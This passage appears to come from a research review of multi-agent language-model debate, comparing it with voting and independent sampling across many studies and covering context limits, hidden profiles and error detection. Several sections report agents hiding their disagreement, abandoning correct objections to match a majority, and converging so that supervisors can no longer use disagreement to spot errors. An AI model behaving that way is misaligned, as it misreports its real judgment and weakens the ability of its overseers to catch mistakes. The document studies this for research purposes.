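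Playing a character at all seems to hurt these models, perhaps because it distracts them from the question. Ferreira and colleagues tested whether the harm arises because very different characters cannot follow each other's reasoning. They built eleven teams for each model, ranging from three nearly identical personas to three very different ones. The nearly identical personas lowered accuracy the most, by 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on common sense. Accuracy then stayed flat or rose slightly as the personas became more different. The result may not extend to roles that suit the task. When Choi and colleagues gave agents jobs such as doctor and psychologist for medical questions, debate slightly outperformed the vote.

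### Revision without peers

Debate can be compared with a vote over separate answers or with agents revising their own answers alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna made the second comparison in *The Cost of Consensus*, and their results on word problems, described earlier, counted against debate. The table gives their results on hard MMLU questions in subjects such as physics, formal logic and accounting, for ten agents that each answered three times.

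| Model | One answer | Debate | Revision after reading unrelated solutions | Revision alone | Tokens per question, debate | Tokens per question, revision alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Revision alone beat debate for all three models on both benchmarks, although Llama's differences were small enough to be due to chance. Revision alone also used less than half the tokens. The gap was largest for Ministral on word problems, where 100 of 300 attempts succeeded with revision alone but failed with debate. In 56 of those 100, most of the ten agents had the right answer before they read each other's answers.

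These teams also show how a weak baseline can mislead. A single Qwen agent answered only 25.6% of the word problems correctly, so debate's 58.8% looks like a large gain, but agents revising alone did slightly better. The accuracy of the first answer was probably low because the prompt asked for at most four lines, and each revision gave the agent more room to reason. One agent with ten times the length limit and an instruction to check its work scored 43.5% on the word problems. On the MMLU questions it scored 66.7%, the same as ten agents revising alone, using 619 tokens instead of 6,170.

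Bertalanič and Fortuna do not test a vote over 30 blind answers, which would take as many model calls as ten agents answering three times each. Their study therefore shows that the peers' text did not help these models, but not how much better or worse independent sampling would have done.

### Length limits that distort the comparison

Some apparent failures of debate are technical faults. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a debate transcript grows with every round. In the first runs by Ferreira and colleagues, five models that write long chains of reasoning filled their windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens and had no room left to reply. They returned empty final answers, which the scoring software counted as wrong. In several debates among seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B, over 90% of final answers were empty.

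With these runs included, debate trailed independent sampling by 1.84 points on average. When the researchers repeated the affected runs with a window of 131,000 tokens, the gap shrank to 0.06 points, effectively a tie.

They also found a software fault that favoured debate. On GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science questions, debate at first led independent sampling by 3.2 points. The software had mistakenly limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens instead of 40,960. Many single attempts ran out of tokens mid-solution, while agents in later rounds of debate could build on a peer's answer and finish early. With the proper limit, debate trailed by 0.6 points, well within the margin of error.

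Bertalanič and Fortuna had a similar problem with Ministral. At a limit of 350 tokens, 82% of its final answers in the MMLU debates were cut off before naming an option, and debate trailed revision alone by 26.3 points. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced the gap to 3.3 points. A debate study that does not report how many answers were empty or incomplete could contain errors this large in either direction.

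### Reading uses up room for thinking

Length limits can also be a real constraint, for example when an operator fixes how many tokens an agent may use. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, built a theory of debate around this case. If an agent has a window of W tokens, the room left for its own reasoning is

g = W − q − (n − 1)·m − c,

where q is the length of the question, n the number of agents, m the average length of a peer's message and c a small fixed overhead. Suppose the window is 2,000 tokens, the question 200, the overhead 100 and each message 300. An agent working alone has 1,700 tokens to think with, an agent in a team of three has 1,100, and one in a team of five has 500. If a solution usually takes 600 tokens, most agents in the larger team will not finish.

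Against this loss, the theory sets the gain from additional votes. It uses the formula for effective voters from the first section in its general form, n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)), where ρ measures how strongly the agents' errors go together. The group does best when

δ · √(effective voters)

is as large as possible, where δ is the probability that an agent gives the right answer minus the probability that it gives the most popular wrong one. With ρ at 0.3, growing the team from three agents to five raises the square root by only about 10%. A drop of more than 9% in δ, caused by the lost thinking room, cancels that gain.

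Nguyen and colleagues then compared actual debates with independent sampling across five open models, four reasoning tasks and many context window sizes. Independent sampling was at least as accurate in 93% of 980 settings, and debate was more accurate by a statistically significant margin in 0.5%. The gap was widest with small windows and almost disappeared with large ones. The result therefore depends on reading and thinking sharing the same window. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues in which debate was more accurate when each agent had its own context.

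### Many short attempts against one long one

The same trade-off arises without debate. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) gave models 216 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and a budget of two dollars per problem. In one method, the model made many separate attempts, each a single reply with a complete program. In another, an agent that could execute and debug its code spent the whole budget on one long run. In a third, the agent made three such runs with a third of the budget each. The separate attempts solved more problems at every budget, measured in either dollars or requests to the model. Some failed agents kept adjusting a method that could not work.

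Dong and Shigida also derived a rule for spending a large budget. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the best choice is to repeat the kind of attempt with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c.

A single reply that costs 5 cents and succeeds 10% of the time scores 2.1 on this measure, while an agent run that costs a dollar and succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.9. Two dollars buys 40 replies, with a 98.5% chance that at least one succeeds, or two agent runs, with an 84% chance. These figures assume that every new attempt has the same chance of success. If the model can't solve the problem, additional replies don't help.

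The experiment counted a problem as solved if the Codeforces judge accepted any of the submitted programs, so one success among 40 failures was enough. A majority vote would have discarded that success. The experiment did not test debate or voting, and its result supports separate attempts most strongly where someone can easily check each answer, which is often impossible in research.

### Where debate wins

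Debate beats voting in some tests. Its largest leads in the next table come from *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026).

| Source | Team and task | Debate's lead | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi | Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, multi-step questions | 3.4 points | Vote over three answers |
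| Zhao and colleagues | Four copies of Qwen3-4B, average of eight tests | 3.2 points | Vote over 20 answers |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Five agents from four models, the weakest one twice, MMLU | 2.8 points | Vote over 15 answers |
| Choi and colleagues | Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B with job roles, medical questions | 1.8 points | Vote over five answers |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Three different strong models, average of four tasks | 0.4 points | Vote over nine answers |

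Hu, Tan and colleagues reported that debate beat voting when agents acted as judges, but their debates used far more computation than the vote, so this section excludes those results.

Most of debate's lead over voting in the study by Zhao and colleagues comes from 60 questions about morality, on which debate scored 50% and a vote over 20 answers scored 30%. On the other seven tests, debate's average lead is 0.8 points. A score of 30% is barely better than guessing among four options, so the model must have preferred a wrong answer to many of the morality questions, and more votes cannot correct that. The same kind of debate brought no gain for the older and smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

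Zhao and colleagues split the gain from debate into three parts:

gain = H·R + M·I − V·L.

Compared with a vote over blind answers, which agents give without seeing each other's, debate gains accuracy by correcting questions the vote got wrong and loses accuracy by spoiling questions the vote got right. Suppose the vote is right on 75% of questions, the vote is wrong but at least one blind answer is right on another 15%, and no blind answer is right on the last 10%. If debate corrects 40% of the second group and 10% of the third but spoils 4% of the first, accuracy rises by 6 + 1 − 3 = 4 percentage points. If it instead spoils 10% of the first group, accuracy falls by half a point, because that group is so much larger than the others.

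Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi limited every method to 960 generated tokens per question. Their debates had two agents and a moderator who gave the final verdict, which differs somewhat from the usual procedure. With Llama, debate beat a vote among independent answers by 3.4 points on 300 multi-step questions, a difference of only ten questions. Debate also generated far more tokens than the vote, so the comparison was not at equal cost. On GSM8K, the same model scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with the vote. With Ministral, the vote beat debate on the multi-step questions, and a single answer beat both methods on GSM8K.

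Llama's gain came from the 74 questions on which three independent answers all differed. Debate corrected the answer on 16 of these and made it wrong on 2. On the other questions, where at least two of the three answers matched, it corrected 31 and made 35 wrong. Using debate only when all three answers differed beat the best single method by 1.3 and 1.7 points for the two models, but differences this small could be due to chance.

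### What is missing for larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and Wang and colleagues tested models up to GPT-4. Most of the open models in the later studies have fewer than 35 billion parameters. Dong and Shigida's main results are for OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, but they did not test debate. None of these comparisons includes a leading model of 2026.

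Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because frontier models already answer nearly every benchmark question correctly, which leaves debate little to improve. They also needed thousands of runs, which small models make affordable. The first reason applies to the benchmarks they used, but not to harder problems that frontier models still get wrong.

The few results for larger models are mixed. Llama-4-Scout, the largest model in the study by Ferreira and colleagues, scored higher in debates with personas than with nine independent answers, by 87% to 83% on MMLU and 91% to 89% on common sense. Each test had 100 questions, so the leads were only four questions and two. Choi and colleagues found debate and voting about equal for Qwen2.5-32B. On Bertalanič and Fortuna's word problems, the same model scored 58.6% with debate and 63.0% with revision alone, a wider gap than for the 7-billion-parameter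 version. The larger agents also ended up with the previous round's most common answer 95.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the smaller ones.

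## When discussion adds something a vote cannot

In most of the tests at equal compute, every agent had the same question and evidence. According to *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), discussion under these conditions mainly revises answers or changes their weight. Discussion can add more when one agent has an argument that the others can check for themselves, because a sound argument should win even against a majority. It can also add more when each agent knows something the others don't, because the right answer may then be one that no agent would give alone.

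### An argument the others can check

One logic puzzle that Wu and colleagues gave to teams of three agents has four characters, exactly one of whom is a spy. Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role. Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth. Olivia says that exactly one of Rachel and Violet is telling the truth. Peter makes a more complicated statement about how many characters are liars.

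Finding the solution takes some searching, since one spy and three truth-tellers or liars can be arranged in 4 · 2³ = 32 ways. With eight characters and one spy, there are 1,024 arrangements. Checking a solution takes a single pass through the statements. If Rachel and Violet are truth-tellers, Olivia is a liar and Peter is the spy, then the first two statements are true, Olivia's is false, and Peter may say anything. Refuting a wrong solution can be even quicker. If an agent labels Rachel and Violet both liars, then Rachel's statement is true, but a liar's statement must be false. This objection is equally valid whether one agent or two proposed the wrong solution.

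The table gives the share of puzzles solved completely, before and after debate.

| Characters in the puzzle | Average agent | Team's majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35.3% → 77.1% | 17.3% → 69.3% |
| 6 | 27.1% → 55.6% | 6.0% → 46.7% |
| 8 | 22.7% → 44.9% | 3.3% → 36.0% |

Before the debate, the vote did worse than the average agent, which happens when one agent has the solution and the other two outvote it. On the four-character puzzles, an average of 1.06 of the three agents started with the complete solution. The vote was right on 17.3% of puzzles, so two or more agents can have had the solution on at most that share, and exactly one agent must have had it on at least 54%. Debate helped many of these teams, but by the same reasoning, only one agent had the solution at the end of at least 23% of puzzles.

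Some of the gain probably comes from extra attempts. The agents revised their whole solution after discussing each character, and Wu and colleagues compared the result only with the agents' first answers.

### Who escapes a wrong majority

Wu and colleagues also tracked each agent's label for the character under discussion. Agents that started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. Although agents could check every claim, those that started in a wrong majority ended up right only 34.4% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini, and 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of the mixed teams. Agents in the minority were more likely to keep a right answer than to correct a wrong one. This helps here, because the group can't adopt a correct argument that its only supporter has dropped.

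The best predictor of a team's final accuracy was its accuracy at the start. Teams that began without a clear majority were also about 8.5 points more accurate at labelling the characters than otherwise similar teams. Changing the order of discussion, adding a second pass and showing the agents each other's confidence made no clear difference.

Wu and colleagues then had another model rate the agents' arguments. Agents that followed well-rated arguments, their own or a peer's, ended up right more than 90% of the time. With most models, agents that didn't were right less than 55% of the time. But the rating model had seen the correct solution, and its instructions reserved the top marks for arguments that correctly identified an error. Following a well-rated argument was therefore close to following an argument for the right answer, so the result is weaker evidence for the value of careful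 reasoning than it seems.

*A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. The study scored debates on 100 MMLU-Pro questions by how well the agents engaged with each other. When most agents started out wrong, the high-scoring debates recovered the right answer in 74% of cases and the low-scoring ones in 40%. But the scores reward agents for changing their answers with good reasons, and a group that starts with a wrong majority can hardly recover unless some agents change their answers, so the scoring method itself accounts for part of the difference.

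### Checkable puzzles that groups still get wrong

A group doesn't always adopt the right answer, even when it is easy to check. In the Wason card task, a psychology puzzle, people see four cards and must choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The right choice is the vowel and the odd number, and anyone can confirm this by asking whether each card's hidden side could break the rule.

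In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human discussions of this task with agents, each starting from the answer one human participant had given before the discussion. When the agents reasoned before answering, 84% of groups agreed on the right cards and 12% on wrong ones. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logic. Nearly all the groups still became unanimous, but 24.7% agreed on the right cards and 74.0% on wrong ones.

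The reworded rule is less natural, and the test used a single model, so the size of the drop may differ with other wordings or models. The drop suggests that the agents had relied on knowing the classic answer, and that in the new version few of them could produce or recognise the argument for the right answer. On the classic version, 91% of groups of reasoning agents gave unanimous answers even when they couldn't see each other's messages, so much of their agreement did not come from discussion.

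Some research claims are easier to check than others. A failing test can show that a program has a bug, and a reader can verify a step of a proof without being able to find the proof. Similarly, the analyst that noticed the body weights in pounds can tell the others to plot the weights by hospital. If it reports only that its result differs, it has one vote out of three. But many research disputes are about questions such as whether patients who left a trial differed from those who stayed in some way that nobody recorded. No agent can settle this by rereading the transcript, so the group relies on how many agents hold each view, how long their arguments are and how confident they sound, which are poor guides. We probably can't infer much about these debates from the puzzle results.

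### Facts that only one agent holds

Suppose four agents advise a town on whether to put a clinic in the old school or the market hall. All four know that the school is cheaper and larger and has more parking, and that the hall is closer to the bus station. Each agent also knows a different drawback of the school: its roof needs replacing, its lease runs out in three years, its only entrance has steps, or the road outside it will close for a year. If every fact counts equally, each agent has three facts for the school and two for the hall, so it picks the school. Together, the agents have three facts for the school and five for the hall.

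Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Without discussion, all four agents vote for the school, and all 400 would if a hundred agents held each private fact. Asking each agent to reconsider alone doesn't help either, since none of them has misjudged the facts it has. The next table shows what happens as the agents share their private facts.

| Private facts mentioned | Agents for the school | Undecided agents | Agents for the hall |
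|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

No one switches to the hall after hearing the first private fact. If the group treats that fact as a minor drawback and votes, the school still wins.

The agents could in principle get the right answer without mentioning any facts, by reporting probabilities. Suppose that each fact doubles the odds of the site it favours. The shared facts then put the odds on the hall at 1 to 4. Each agent's private fact raises them to 1 to 2, so each agent gives the hall a probability of one third. Anyone who knows both figures can work out that each agent's private fact doubled the odds, and can combine the four:

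(1/4) · 2 · 2 · 2 · 2 = 4.

The odds are 4 to 1 for the hall, a probability of 80%, although no agent put it above 33%. A vote loses the strength of each agent's evidence, because all four answers are just "school". This method requires the private facts to be independent of each other given the right answer. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* stresses that each agent must also report exactly the probability its evidence implies, which is hard for a language model.

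### Why groups of people leave the deciding facts out

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) tested whether people pool their facts when they get the chance. They asked groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two each had four good and four bad. In some groups, every student saw the complete profiles. In the others, each student saw only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones, although the four students together had the complete profiles.

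Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information, even though the researchers had warned members that others might know different things. Discussion often strengthened the mistake. In the groups whose information consistently favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% afterwards. The seven groups with divided information that did choose A all included at least two members who preferred A from the start.

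Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. A fact that four people know has four chances of coming up, and a fact that one person knows has only one. If each member mentions any given fact with probability 0.5, a shared fact comes up with probability

1 − 0.5⁴ = 94%,

and a private one with probability 50%. In the clinic example, at least three of the four private facts would come out only 31% of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, which makes things worse, because in a hidden profile the private facts count against everyone's first choice.

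Later studies of human groups support this account. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that groups of three spent more of their discussion on shared facts, but that only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decision. Longer discussion doesn't seem to help. A meta-analysis of 72 studies, described in The Psychologist, found that groups that talked more tended to share less unique information. Conflicting interests don't explain the failure either, because most groups in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* picked the worse option even though their members had the same preferences and a financial reason to choose well.

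Believing that a question has a definite answer seems to help. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), students discussed a murder mystery with the critical clues divided among them. Among groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve the case, 67% named the culprit, compared with 35% of those that believed they didn't and could only make a judgment. The groups that believed they could solve the case also talked more about the critical clues.

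### Language models with divided evidence

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent given all the facts. Discussion still helped, since agents were right only 8% to 22% of the time beforehand. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, while GPT-5 Nano did not improve with discussion.

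Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the tasks. Discussion raised the scores of human groups from 12.5% to 38.5%, and those of GPT-4.1 groups from 0.8% to 23.3%. Individuals given all the facts scored 60.4% if they were people and 73.3% if they were agents, so the agents were better than people at using the facts but worse at sharing them in discussion.

Another experiment traced the failure to agents not sharing all their facts. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 3.7% of the time. When the software made every agent disclose all its facts in its first message, this rose to 92.6%. Telling the agents to share everything was much less effective, raising accuracy from 23.3% to 46.7% on the three tasks above. Discussion also seemed to help less in larger groups. It raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though groups of seven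 were tested on only five tasks.

More capable models may do better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of the company's own Claude models, in which groups of four agents split the evidence and chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. Each model played 400 episodes. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, because the facts that all the agents shared favored the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so splitting the evidence lowered even Mythos 5's accuracy by about 15 points.

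For the group to succeed in this test, an agent has to realise that its private fact matters and press it, and the others have to give that fact more weight than the apparent consensus. Trusting a lone dissenter has its own risks, which Anthropic measured by having an agent choose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The company argues that just making agents more trusting or more sceptical would fix one failure and worsen the other. Yet Mythos 5 did best in both tests, so a model can improve at both by getting better at judging which reports to trust.

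### How much silence a correct minority can survive

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a few agents with the right answer can turn a group. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority hides this and states the majority's answer with probability c. If it does, it comes to hold that answer itself with probability a. Otherwise it states its own answer, and agents that see dissent may reconsider. The net rate at which reconsidering leads to right answers rather than wrong ones is γ. When very few agents are right, each round multiplies their number by about

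1 − c·a + (1 − c)·γ.

The correct minority grows only if c, the rate at which agents hide their disagreement, is below γ / (γ + a). If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the threshold is about 55%. The minority then grows by 27% a round if agents hide their disagreement 30% of the time, and shrinks by 17% a round if they hide it 70% of the time.

The researchers estimated these rates from the conversations of nine models. In their own hidden-profile tasks and on two of three other benchmarks, discussion helped less the further a team's c was above its threshold. Forcing agents always to state the majority's answer nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. Forbidding this helped only GPT-4o mini among the four models, because the other three already gave the same answers in public as in private.

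Models that reason before answering voiced more disagreement, but they also adopted the majority's answer more readily and mostly shared facts that supported their own choice. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive facts and gained more from discussion. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that more capable models do better. The difference may arise because Mansuri and colleagues limited each message to a recommendation and at most one private fact, so a strong model could not explain why its fact mattered. Their equation also tracks only answers, not facts. Teams recovered from a wrong majority more often than it predicted, and they did so when members shared the hidden facts.

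### Choosing between silence and talk

Whether a team should talk depends on how often the evidence is divided among its members. Suppose a blind vote is right on 80% of ordinary questions and no hidden profiles, while discussion is right on 76% of ordinary questions and 30% of hidden profiles, roughly the HiddenBench average. Discussion is then more accurate overall if hidden profiles make up more than 0.04/0.34, or about 12%, of the questions. If discussion lowers accuracy on ordinary questions by 10 points instead of four, the break-even share rises to 25%. If the loss is four points but the model solves 85% of hidden profiles through discussion, the break-even share is below 5%.

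An operator rarely knows this share and can't infer it from the blind answers. Four agents that agree on the school look the same as four agents that agree because the question is easy. A policy of debating only when the blind answers all differ would therefore skip every hidden profile of this kind, though it slightly beat the alternatives in one of the equal-cost studies.

The way the operator divides the work is a better clue. Agents that each read a different part of the literature hold different evidence by design, and a vote among their conclusions ignores most of it. Agents that analyse the same dataset can also end up with different evidence as they work, as happened when only one of the three medical analysts plotted the weights. A discussion would save that agent's result only if the agent brought up the plot before the group settled and the others then looked at it.

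## How convergence hides errors that disagreement would have shown

A supervisor who never hears about the plot of body weights may still notice that one of the three analysts got a different result, which is reason enough to check the data again. Disagreement helps find errors in this way as long as it is more common when the team's answer is wrong than when it is right. By removing disagreement, a discussion can therefore make a team's errors much harder to find, even if its accuracy doesn't change.

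### Three agents before and after they talk

The table covers 1,000 yes-or-no questions answered by the three agents from the first section, each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. In this example, every discussion ends with all three agents adopting the majority answer from the blind round.

| Outcome | Questions before talking | Questions after talking |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 512 | 896 |
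| Two right, one wrong | 384 | 0 |
| One right, two wrong | 96 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 8 | 104 |

The majority answer is right on 896 of the 1,000 questions (89.6%) both before and after the agents talk. Before they talk, the agents are unanimous on 520 questions (52%) and wrong on only 8 of those (1.5%). The majority makes 104 errors, and an agent dissents on 96 of them (92%). After they talk, the agents are unanimous on every question, so a unanimous answer is wrong 10.4% of the time.

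Suppose the supervisor has time to check 480 answers and always finds the right one. There are exactly 480 split votes before the discussion, and checking them leaves 8 errors. After the discussion, no vote looks more doubtful than any other, so the supervisor can only check 480 answers at random, which would find about 50 errors and leave 54.

When agents already share errors, disagreement gives less warning that the majority is wrong, so convergence has less warning to remove. In the earlier example with trap questions, the agents never communicate but tend to fail on the same fifth of the questions. The majority is wrong 18.5% of the time, and at least one agent dissents in only 45% of those cases.

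### Seven judges and 600 programs

Shu measured how quickly disagreement disappears in a real panel. Seven models from seven companies judged whether each of 600 short programs, written by seven other models, was correct. A full set of tests established the true answer for each program. The judges voted blind and then debated for three rounds, with the verdicts and short excerpts of reasoning described earlier.

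For many programs, the software could not extract a verdict from at least one judge's reply, and Shu dropped those programs. The table covers the 291 programs that had seven readable verdicts in every round.

| Round | Unanimous verdicts | Votes of 4 to 3 | Individual verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | 10 | |
| 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% |

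Nearly all of the convergence happened in the first round of debate. Accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%, because the debate corrected two wrong majorities and overturned no correct ones. Among judges that changed their verdict in the first round, 96.3% moved toward the majority of their peers. That figure comes from a slightly larger set of 323 programs and excludes six judges that had seen a tie. One judge correctly found a bug, then withdrew its objection on the grounds that most reviewers considered the program correct.

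In the blind round the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After the third round the majority was wrong on 22 programs, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous.

But the lost disagreement was a weaker warning of error than these counts suggest. The blind judges disagreed on 60% of the 291 programs, including many that the majority judged correctly. The majority was wrong on 9.1% of the programs with a dissenter and 7.0% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A close vote was a better sign of error. Among all 600 programs, the blind majority was wrong on 34.7% of the 4-to-3 votes and 14.5% of the rest.

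### A test result that comes too late

Shu also tried adding outside evidence to the vote by running each program on a fixed fifth of the tests and replacing one judge's verdict with the result (pass or fail). Doing this for each of the seven judges in turn on 291 programs gives 2,037 trials per round.

Replacing one judge's vote with a test result can change the outcome only if the vote was 4 to 3. If five judges call a faulty program correct and two do not, replacing one of the five with a failed test leaves four against three, and the program still passes. In the blind round, the test result changed the outcome in 8 trials, correcting it each time. It changed no outcomes in the later rounds.

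The effect is small, because the eight trials concern only two programs. For each program, the test result corrected the verdict when it replaced any of the four judges in the majority. Among all the 4-to-3 votes in the full set of 600, the test result raised accuracy by 5.8 points, but the margin of error includes zero. The experiment is better evidence for the arithmetic than for the value of this particular test. Once a debate has removed the close votes, one additional vote cannot change the verdict, however good the evidence behind it. Letting the test overrule the whole panel would avoid this limit, but after a debate the votes no longer help to decide which verdicts to overrule.

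### How much of the convergence came from peers

The judges might have converged because their peers persuaded them. To test this, Shu repeated the first round of debate with different messages, starting from the same blind verdicts. The table covers the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every version.

| What the judges received | Unanimous verdicts afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the blind round) | 43.2% |
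| A request to take a second careful look | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| The peers' real verdicts, without reasoning | 89.6% |
| The peers' real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% |

Most of the rise in unanimity occurred without peers, and peers' verdicts alone accounted for more than half of the rest. Adding their reasoning raised unanimity by another 4.3 points, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 8.1. Part of that small increase may come from the longer message rather than its arguments.

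Shu does not establish why seven models that cannot see each other agree so much more on a second look. Perhaps they judge code by similar standards, and a second look removes some of the random variation in their first verdicts.

In the version with random peer verdicts, 89.5% of the judges that changed their verdicts moved toward the majority they had seen. The share of verdicts that changed was similar in all four versions (between 10.4% and 11.8%), so the peers seem to have influenced the direction of the changes more than their number.

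A jump in unanimity after a debate therefore does not measure peer pressure, and neither did the changed answers in the GPT-4o experiment. But the cause makes little difference to a supervisor who relies on disagreement. A system that asks each agent to double-check its work in private before reporting could lose most of its split votes without any discussion, so Shu recommends applying outside checks to the blind verdicts.

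### What the experiment leaves out

The dropped programs were much harder than the ones that remained. The blind judges had split 4 to 3 on 31.1% of the programs lost in the first round of debate, compared with 3.7% of those that stayed. The blind majority was wrong on 107 of the 600 programs, and 83 of those 107 are missing from the final 291. The experiment followed the panel's easier cases through the debate, so it cannot show what would have happened to most of the panel's errors.

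Most of the unreadable replies came from one judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, which was involved in 256 of the 277 first-round losses. Without it, unanimity rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, so the pattern does not depend on that judge. But the analysis without it still covers only 298 programs.

A yes-or-no verdict also makes unanimity easy to reach, because a judge that gives up its verdict has only one other to adopt. On a question with ten options, agents that abandon their answers may switch to different ones. The judges also had little room to argue, since each could write at most 400 tokens. A smaller experiment with 141 cases from a mathematics benchmark had a similar result. One round of debate raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2%, and unanimous wrong verdicts rose from one to seven.

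### Disputes that end in a wrong consensus

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) counted the cases where models agreed on a wrong answer to questions with ten options. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) answered 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions from eight subjects, first without seeing each other's answers and then in three rounds of debate.

The models disagreed in the blind round on 1,963 questions. On 469 of these (23.9%), they ended up unanimously wrong. The share was highest in law (34.8%) and lowest in mathematics (12.1%). Another 117 questions on which the models had agreed from the start ended in a wrong consensus, for a total of 586, or 14.1% of all questions.

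The models' initial disagreements were informative about later errors. When the models had disagreed in their blind answers, 23.9% of questions ended in a wrong consensus, compared with 5.3% when they had agreed. After the debate, the models were unanimous on 4,020 questions, and nothing in their final answers separated the 586 errors from the rest. These figures do not show that the debate caused the errors. The disputed questions were presumably harder, and the majority may already have been wrong on many of them. The debate also led the models to agree on the right answer in at least 1,356 of the disputes.

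Wang and colleagues looked for a warning of errors in the models' stated probabilities. Each of the three models gave a probability for every option, and the software averaged them. It then used questions with known answers to choose a cut-off that the right option's average exceeds about 95% of the time. On a new question, the software keeps every option above the cut-off and passes the question to a person if more than one remains. This method, conformal prediction, guarantees that the right option is among those kept at least 95% of the time. The guarantee holds on average over questions similar to those used to set the cut-off, and only if the number of debate rounds is fixed in advance.

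After the last round, this rule flagged 81.9% of the wrong agreements and 31.9% of the right ones. Results varied greatly by subject. In law, the rule kept an average of 6.9 of the ten options and flagged nearly all agreements, including 95.9% of the right ones. In mathematics, it missed 31 of the 35 wrong agreements.

Simpler rules did about as well as the calibrated method. Flagging every question on which the top option's average probability was below 95% caught 79.4% of the wrong agreements and 26.8% of the right ones. The agents had disagreed in the blind round on 80% of the 586 questions that ended in wrong agreement, and on roughly 40% of those that ended in right agreement. An operator who kept the blind answers and checked the questions on which they differed could therefore have found about as many of the errors as the calibrated method did, but would have checked somewhat more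 right answers.

### Errors that agents share before they talk

Blind answers can signal a possible error only if the agents do not all make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using the published answers of several hundred models on two leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option.

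| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

When two models are both wrong, a reader can notice an error if the models' answers differ. On HELM, when both models were wrong, their answers differed only 40% of the time, compared with the two thirds expected if they had picked at random.

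The random baseline is not quite fair, because exam writers make some wrong options tempting, and two unrelated people would often choose the same one. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the questions, but the questions alone do not explain why models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors than others.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models have more similar errors, even when they come from different companies. This is probably because strong models make few careless slips, so their remaining errors come from misleading questions and mistakes in the answer key. Teams that combine the best models are therefore less likely to get independent opinions. Shared errors also weaken checking, because a model that marks another's work accepts any wrong answer it would have given itself. In Kim and colleagues' tests, judges systematically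 overrated models less accurate than themselves.

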